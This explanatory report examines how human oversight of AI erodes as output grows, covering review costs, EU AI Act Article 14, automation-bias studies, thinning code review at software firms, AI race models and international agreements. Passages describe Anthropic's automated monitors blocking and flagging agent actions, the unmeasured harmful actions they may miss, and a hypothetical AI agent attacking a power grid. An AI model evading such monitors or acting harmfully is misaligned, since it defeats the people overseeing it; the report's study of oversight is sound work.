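A rule about irreversible decisions would miss nearly every step of the slow failure in the "Autonomous Economy" story, because a company can easily give the job of drafting emails back to people in the first year. That becomes hard only later, once the old staff have left and nobody has learned their work. A rule about roles could apply before then, since it would keep a person in the job even when each case has low stakes, but it would cost much more.

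### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean three arrangements that give a person very different amounts of control. Under approval, often called "human in the loop", the AI recommends a decision and nothing happens until a person agrees, as when a loan officer signs each refusal. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under later review, a person examines a sample of decisions, or those someone has complained about, after they have taken effect.

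| Form of oversight | When a person acts | What happens if nobody acts | What the cost mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the decision takes effect | Nothing | The number of decisions |
| Supervision | While the system is running | The decision stands | The number of systems and how fast they act |
| Later review | After the decision has taken effect | The decision stands | The size of the sample or the number of complaints |

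Requiring human approval suits irreversible decisions because it is the only form of oversight that is safe when the human is absent or asleep. Supervision works if the system acts more slowly than the person watching it, but the trading programs in the flash crash of 2010 acted too fast for that. Later review is useful when someone can still correct the mistake, for example by reopening a refused loan application.

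A company can gradually lose human oversight without ever deciding to give it up, as Hendrycks's hypothetical company with AI-written advertisements did.

### What a check costs

Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper check of each takes six minutes. Checking them all takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days. If the volume rises tenfold, the company needs 1,250 people to keep spending six minutes on each decision. If it keeps the same staff, each decision gets 36 seconds, though the company can still truthfully say that a person approves every decision.

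Whether a company would choose to pay for human review depends on what the checks catch. At $40 an hour for a reviewer, a six-minute check costs $4. If the AI is wrong once in 100 decisions and reviewers notice half of its mistakes, they have to check 200 decisions to catch one mistake, which costs $800. A company that considers only its own losses will pay for the checks if a typical mistake costs it more than $800.

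Now suppose a better model is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions. Catching each mistake then costs $8,000, so the checks are probably no longer worth the money to the company. But if the model also handles ten times as many decisions, it still makes 100 mistakes a day. Better AI can therefore remove a company's financial reason to check decisions without reducing the number of people harmed by mistakes.

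Checking a random sample takes far less time than reviewing every decision. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate how many randomly chosen pieces of work an auditor has to examine to be 99 percent sure of finding at least one failure. The auditor needs 17 if a quarter of the work is faulty, and 90 if 5 percent is. By the same formula, a reviewer needs a sample of 459 to find mistakes that occur once in 100 decisions. At six minutes each, that takes about 46 hours, or one day for six people, whether the AI has made 10,000 decisions or 100,000.

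Reviewing the sample would show the company that something is wrong, but it wouldn't help the other people whose cases went wrong that day. It would also show nothing if the reviewers didn't recognise mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, override them, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

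The Act covers users of AI as well as suppliers. It applies before anything has gone wrong, because it classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose. It lists eight high-risk areas, including education, employment, policing, border control and essential services such as credit and public benefits. Military systems are exempt.

In employment, the list covers AI that ranks job applicants or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss, but not an employer's decision to replace a whole department with AI. In insurance, it covers the pricing of life and health policies but not the handling of claims, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to an insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI.

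The Act requires only supervision for most high-risk systems. It requires strict approval only when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as an image of the face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For all other listed uses, the Act sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of decisions per overseer. A court might well rule that 36 seconds is too short for "effective" oversight, but an employer can't learn that from the text. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the Act is also vague about how well the overseer must understand the system.

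None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in June the Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and the Council approved it the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The oversight duty itself is unchanged, but the listed uses now have until 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028.

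The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments mostly postponed the requirements. People who think the Act requires too little also object to the delay, because companies will spend another 16 months building their work around AI before they have to show that anyone can oversee it. By then, some of the people who could have overseen it will have left.

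### Whether people catch the mistakes

The Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite good reason to doubt it, but awareness alone may not prevent it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green compared 41 such policies with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because the promise of a human check made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and to blame the people assigned to check them. Green wanted agencies to show in advance, with evidence, that their form of oversight works, and to submit the plan to public review.

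*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. Working together helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments.

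That is a problem for human oversight, since AI is now better than people at many more tasks than it was in those experiments, which date from 2020 to 2023. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for irreversible decisions. A reviewer who spoils a few good decisions but prevents one disaster may be well worth having, and an experiment of many small tasks can't detect that benefit.

More recent experiments have tested automation bias with language models. In one small study, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and they were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others.

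*Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), describes a much larger study, in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to mark wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. This matters for the design of oversight because in most offices approving the AI's answer takes one click, while rejecting it takes several minutes of work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

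Overseers may also lose the skills they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

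Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI later scored 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for those who wrote the code themselves, and they weren't significantly faster. Like the previous study's result, the lower score is a small-scale example of enfeeblement. It is probably the more worrying of the two for oversight in the long run, since today's beginners will have to check AI's work in ten years.

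None of this proves that oversight has to fail. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and relied less on the machine. An employer could also test its reviewers by inserting known mistakes into the cases they review, much as airports test security staff with images of weapons. A law could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of these mistakes, which would be much harder to satisfy with a 36-second glance than a requirement that somebody sign.

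### What happened to review in software

Software companies have automated faster than most, and they keep records of who checked what. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a "pull request", and a colleague traditionally reads it before it goes in. Human approval of each decision was therefore normal in software long before AI.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each engineer completed. They met the target in ten months. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

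The total number of changes more than tripled because the number of developers also grew, but the number of people reviewing the changes rose by only half. The company filled the gap mostly with automated reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

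People approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. They therefore reviewed more changes in total, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and almost all of the extra reviews were silent approvals. The company decided to double output and review didn't scale with it, though nobody there seems to have decided that people should understand less of its code.

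The share of the company's code changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It is weaker evidence that the company could do without human review, because reversals don't capture unnoticed security holes or code that works today but that no one will be able to maintain in three years. Everyone also got the automated reviewers at about the same time, so there was no comparison group that kept its human reviewers.

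One company with generous AI budgets may not be typical, but public projects have changed in a similar direction. Bodkin and colleagues examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Leaving aside changes from accounts that submit in bulk, reviewers still checked about 80 percent of those with no sign of AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026 they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and only 36 percent as many on changes where AI had visibly helped. For the bulk accounts, the share of changes that received any human review fell below 30 percent. Comments are a rough measure of attention, and some AI code may need fewer of them.

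AI developers themselves have gone further. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Citing a securities filing, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that Claude's share was above 90 percent by September and that the typical engineer's daily code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours a day to read the same proportion at the same speed.

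An automated reviewer reads every proposed code change at Anthropic. When the company ran it on old code, it found about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai service and missed the rest. The bugs it found had got past the checks in place at the time, so the result shows that automated review adds something to human review. It doesn't show how the tool would perform in place of human reviewers.

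Research is following the same course. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude models also produced the ratings behind these figures, which is an example of the same trend. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do this without understanding the result. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says of his own work, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

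Anthropic relies mostly on software to supervise the AI agents that carry out tasks on its computers. According to a summary of the company's figures on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second monitor checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions both monitors missed.

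Software is well suited to light review because developers can usually undo a bad change within hours. The same staffing would be far more dangerous for decisions about medical treatment or air strikes. The software evidence does show that human review shrinks when output multiplies, even among people who know the risk. Anthropic had itself warned in June that human review would become the bottleneck once people could no longer read code as fast as Claude wrote it.

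Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to slow this down. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work at an AI company and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, like the oral examination of a thesis. If nobody could explain an essential part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could. After repeated failures, the team would lose its right to release anything.

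This would test whether a person understands, which a signature does not, and sampling would keep it affordable. No company has tried it. The proposal is designed for a handful of AI developers with expert auditors on site, and Bodkin and colleagues expect it to be hard to extend much further. They admit that competitive pressure might lead even these companies to weaken the audits, and they think a legal requirement for all competitors would be the best protection.

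### Why costly limits invite evasion

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow failure much like the one in the overviews, and consider limiting AI's role as a response. Such limits give up some of the value AI would otherwise produce. They argue that the more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

In the review example, the incentive to break the rule grows in proportion to the number of decisions. A company that secretly cuts its checks from six minutes to 36 seconds saves $36,000 a day with 10,000 daily decisions and $360,000 with 100,000. At that higher volume, an honest competitor has to pay the full $400,000 a day for checks and recover it from customers, who can't see any difference in the service.

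Companies can also evade the rule legally, by describing the AI's output as a draft that their staff merely finalise, or by moving the work to a country without such a rule. The AI Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption is sensible for a program that sorts documents, but it gives companies a reason to understate what their systems do.

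The argument is persuasive, but it leaves out the expected penalty for breaking a limit. Some expensive limits have lasted for decades because violations are easy to see. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit of every large passenger jet, although software does most of the flying and the second salary is a considerable cost. Manufacturers have pressed for a single pilot during the cruise, but in 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be equally safe, and the rule stayed.

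An inspector can count pilots much more easily than the decisions a claims handler has really thought about, so oversight rules would work better if they required something easy to check. A rule could set a maximum number of cases per reviewer or a minimum score for catching planted mistakes. Either would make compliance more expensive, which would increase the incentive to lobby against the rule, but would also make secret evasion harder.

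### Nuclear launch as a test

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made similar pledges in 2022, but this was the first that China had made with the United States. The one-sentence statement is not a treaty, does not define human control, and gives neither country a way to verify the other's compliance.

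In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle that a nuclear launch requires positive human action. A year later the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the countries that voted against it. Governments seem much more willing to state the principle themselves than to let others write the details.

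By the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, human control of nuclear launches should be among the easiest limits to keep. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Keeping a human in charge takes a few minutes of one leader's time, for a decision that may never arise, and no state would save money by automating it. An accidental launch would also be ruinous for the country that made it, so each state has a reason to keep a human in charge even if its rivals don't. An insurer has no such reason to keep its claims staff when its rivals automate.

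Requiring a human decision slows a state's response to an attack. A leader may have only minutes between a warning and the arrival of the first missiles, and a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate the response. The Soviet Union partly automated its own in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if an attack had destroyed the high command. By most accounts, it still left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. In the "Automated Warfare" story by Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders insist for years on a human in the loop, then gradually give it up because they don't trust their enemies to keep one. The incentive to evade the limit is therefore weak in peacetime but could become very strong in a crisis or after an advance in missile technology. Without inspections, neither side would know whether the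 other had kept to the limit.

The pledge also covers only the decision to launch, not the use of AI to detect missiles, judge whether the signal is real and list the options for a response. A president who has eight minutes and sees only such a system's output is in much the same position as the reviewer with 36 seconds. Petrov could overrule his computer because he knew it was new and unproven and thought a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles. For human control to mean much, the people who assess the warning would need that kind of independent knowledge and a source of information that doesn't pass through the same AI.

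## Agreements between countries and between companies

A government that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi promised in Lima, loses little if another government breaks the same promise. Other limits on AI are harder for a country to keep if others don't. A country that makes its developers test for an extra six months gives foreign developers six months to catch up, and a country that makes its companies keep human staff raises their costs.

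An agreement should remove the fear of being undercut. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries will keep to high safety standards more readily if they worry less about this. In the ideal world they describe, developers trust one another to be careful and spend years testing one generation of AI before starting on the next.

### Promises, standards and treaties

Hendrycks and colleagues mention informal agreements, international standards, and treaties on how countries develop, use and monitor AI. Leaders can make or drop an informal agreement quickly. A standard is a technical document, for example on how to test a model, and matters only where a law or a customer requires it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and can provide for inspectors and penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues expect agreements with strong verification and enforcement to work best, but they don't explain how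 either would work for AI.

The history of arms control suggests they are right about verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Hendrycks and colleagues use the accident as an example of poor organisational safety, but it also shows that a treaty without verification can fail to stop a weapons programme. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch each other's countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles in total.

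Even a well-verified agreement may cover too few countries. Critch and Russell warn that partial rules may only determine where harmful algorithms operate, and they give the privacy laws of the European Union and California as examples. The European law has had mixed effects abroad. Some American newspapers blocked European readers to avoid complying, while Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere. A company that wants access to a rich market may find it simplest to follow that market's rules worldwide, but it has less reason to do so if the rules slow down its main product.

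### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the fear of being undercut mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

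A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill, and the result depends on which team cuts more corners.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. The expected gain from lowering safety is therefore ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case a disaster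 is now slightly more likely. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), which leaves a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

If each team also knows its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second-strongest team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with μ set to 1.

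| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because they make it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams take fewer risks. The race is safest when no team knows how any team is doing, including itself, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

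Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust and sharing technology would reduce enmity, and that mergers would reduce the number of teams. Teams could also agree to be safer than they would be on their own. In the case at the top left of the table, each team wins half the time and its AI works half the time, so each can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both promise complete safety and keep the promise, each can expect 0.5, with no risk of disaster.

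Either team could still cheat. If one secretly lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins two races out of three and raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. The honest team's payoff falls to 0.33, and the risk of disaster rises to 12 percent. The promise is therefore unstable. The cheater gains only about 0.04, so even a fairly small expected penalty would deter it, but cheating is hard to detect.

### Later models and experiments

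The 2013 model has one round and one winner, so no team can respond to a rival's recklessness. In *To regulate or not*, a 2019 analysis of the race for AI supremacy, development takes many rounds, and careful teams pay for precautions and move more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also models a race with many rounds, and adds a chance that others discover a careless team's behaviour. If they do, customers reject the team's product and it earns nothing in that round.

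Suppose careless teams develop 1.5 times as fast, and two teams share the market in each round in proportion to their speed. Against a careful rival, a careless team gets 60 percent of the market instead of the half it would get by being careful. If precautions cost nothing, a one-in-six chance of being caught cancels this advantage. If they cost a tenth of the market's value, the chance has to be one in three. Neither detection rate is very demanding, but the calculation leaves out the value of winning the race itself, which could be far larger than a round's sales.

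*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses its speed continuously, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate between those extremes. In one pattern of behaviour, the company that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. If the companies are level, both pause, unless they are already too far ahead of what is safe.

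*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the results of a model by Fudenberg and Koh with the same structure. Companies can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. This last result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest, because companies in a long race can react to each other. A company that sees its rival break a pause can resume work, and this threat helps deter the rival from breaking it. Openness about progress may therefore be dangerous without an agreement but necessary to sustain one.

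According to the same paper, developers feel pressure to race because they are impatient for the benefits, because some of the danger they create falls on others, and because they are competing for the prize. Agreements between companies mainly address the competition. Two companies that cooperated perfectly might still move too fast for everyone else, because most of the people they endanger have no part in the agreement.

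Researchers have also run race experiments with people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development costs money and moves a company forward one step, while unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps but adds to its risk of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, but the players don't know when it will end. The leader wins a prize.

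In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants in a simple game risk much less than a company or a state does, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result suggests that whichever party thinks it is losing will be the first to abandon an agreement, and that a country trying to keep its rival behind may be making that rival less careful.

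### Summits, the United Nations, and talks with China

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself. Most have published frameworks since, but nobody can penalise a company that ignores its limits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the summit in New Delhi a year later focused more on economic development and access to AI.

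The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, is to summarize the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is to bring governments together, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel could help governments agree on what is happening, which is unusually difficult when a failure unfolds slowly. Neither body can make rules, and the panel's remit excludes military AI.

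The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the only binding treaty in May 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) complain in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it doesn't address human extinction. Its subject is still closer to slow failure than that of most safety rules, because a gradual loss of human control would also be a loss of democratic control. But its drafters deliberately kept the principles very general, so it is hard to say what a government would have to do differently.

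Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI. They combine the right to life in human rights law with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a failure to prevent possibly irreversible harm. This argument could help someone sue a government that did nothing. It seems less useful against enfeeblement, because people who had lost control of their institutions might still be alive and well fed.

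The most important talks are between the United States and China. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also planned an agreement on military crisis communications, but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe a further dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November.

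A direct line could prevent a disaster if, for example, an AI agent in one country attacked the other's power grid and each government had to work out whether the other had ordered it. It would do little about the competition that produced the agent, or about a gradual failure, which may involve no incident to report. Within a week of the visit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

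### Companies that ask for a slowdown

Druzin and colleagues note that an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no pause followed. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down together is more realistic than asking any one company to stop.

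In September, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Axios later reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Their support is some evidence for the collective action problem, because people leading a race have no obvious reason to complain about it unless they feel unable to leave. Their support may also be partly for publicity, and a leader who wants everyone to slow down gives up much less than one who slows down first.

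On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

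Amodei described the accord as "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's reaction fits the view that such an accord could establish habits that a law later makes compulsory, and Sacks's fits the view that it could make the law seem unnecessary. According to Basu, its terms were to press ahead and "police yourselves", so it did not meet the call for a slower pace.

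### Why competition law gets in the way

The companies could in principle agree among themselves to pause, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

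In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applies this law to coordinated pausing, a scheme by Alaga and Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the result and stop similar work. They all investigate the danger and resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves.

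| How the pause comes about | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable; a court may treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output |
| Each company separately promises a shared auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Substantial, though independent and objective tests could help persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
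| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

The agreements that companies could most easily enforce among themselves are the most likely to violate antitrust law. The private agreements with the least legal risk depend on public pressure, which a competitor can outlast. This is a good argument for a legal requirement, which removes the antitrust problem and binds companies that would have refused to sign.

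Companies already cooperate in less ambitious ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranges for its members to share some information about risks. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already released. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most cooperation of this kind. Companies may still hesitate, because competitors and customers, as well as the government, can sue, and because the American authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

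A 1993 law protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason and by letting companies limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It doesn't cover agreements to limit output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are open to review, end after a set time, and begin only in response to a defined danger. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would protect exchanges of information and assistance meant to reduce the risks of frontier models, much as a 2015 law protects exchanges meant to counter cyberattacks. These limits are sensible because companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety could also use the agreement to keep prices high or protect a lead.

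Competition law also constrains employers that want to slow automation. The two insurers in the earlier example would both be better off if they both kept their claims staff, but a contract to do so would look like an agreement to keep costs and prices up. One lawful alternative is collective bargaining, which American competition law largely exempts. Unions can negotiate limits on automation for many employers at once. For example, the 2025 contract for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts kept a ban on fully automated equipment.

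This kind of agreement directly reduces the pressure to adopt automation, because every port operator it covers keeps its workers on the same terms. It works at ports partly because a ship bound for New York can't easily unload in another country. It is harder to apply to work that can move abroad, such as claims handling, and only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

### What an inspector could count

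Agreements about the developer race would be easier to verify than agreements about biological weapons were, because training a leading model takes equipment that is hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would draw 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. An inspector could find such a site from electricity records or satellite images and count the chips inside.

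Critch and Russell want companies to file reports on their computing that outsiders can audit, much as they already do for money and controlled substances. They cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, that would require reports on clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. On the assumptions above, a cluster of that size would take eight years to finish the training run, so the threshold leaves a wide margin.

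The margin will shrink as training becomes more efficient. At the rate Bengio and colleagues estimate, about 2,000 chips will be enough for the same three-month job three years from now. Inspectors who know where the chips are also won't necessarily know how they are being used, because the same data centre can train a new model, answer customers' questions, or run thousands of AI agents that do research. To find out, they would need companies' records of how the chips were used, which contain commercial and military secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, so inspectors will find it harder to get access as the race becomes more dangerous.

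The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AI with general human abilities, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford 32,000 chips, so an agreement among a handful of states could probably cover nearly all the most capable models for the next few years.

Inspectors would have nothing comparable to count in gradual automation. The United States alone has about six million firms with employees. An inspector would find the same software and computers at an insurer that has stopped checking its AI's decisions as at one that still checks them carefully. Falling staff numbers wouldn't be conclusive either, since a company can shrink because it is losing customers. Reports from developers wouldn't provide the missing evidence, for the same reasons that developers would struggle to police their customers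 under a licence.

Treaties can still affect what happens in countless workplaces. Every member of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, has ratified its convention against the worst forms of child labour. The states report on their own progress and send their own inspectors. By the organisation's estimates, the number of children in child labour fell from about 246 million in 2000 to 138 million in 2024. Rising incomes and more schools probably account for much of the decline, and the remaining number is enormous. The convention is still a more realistic model for agreements about automation than missile inspections are, but it requires governments that already want the result and a practice that inspectors can recognise on sight. Automation would be harder to inspect, because a manager who no longer understands the company's accounts is less obvious than a child working in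 a mine.

### Countries that act alone

Countries, like companies, have an incentive to evade costly limits. A country that restricts AI gives up some economic growth. If others don't follow, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least control. Suppose two economies start at the same size, but one limits AI and grows 3 percent a year, while the other doesn't and grows 6 percent. After 20 years, the cautious one is a little over half the size of the other. It can afford fewer weapons and has less influence over international rules, so its citizens may keep control of institutions that matter less and less.

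A cautious country may not understand what it is competing against. In Critch and Russell's story about automated companies, leaders in more conservative places try to learn how these companies produce so much so cheaply. But the companies keep no records that people can easily read, and audits reveal little.

The argument is strongest for broad limits. If a country required human judgement only in courts, elections, the armed forces and a few other areas, its annual growth might fall by closer to a tenth of a percentage point than three points. Its economy would then be about 2 percent smaller after 20 years, which few voters would notice. Countries also accept much larger economic costs for things they value. Western Europeans work far fewer hours than Americans and produce less per person as a result, but this has not led to their being conquered. Military competition leaves less room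 for such choices, because a country with a slightly slower army may lose everything in a war.

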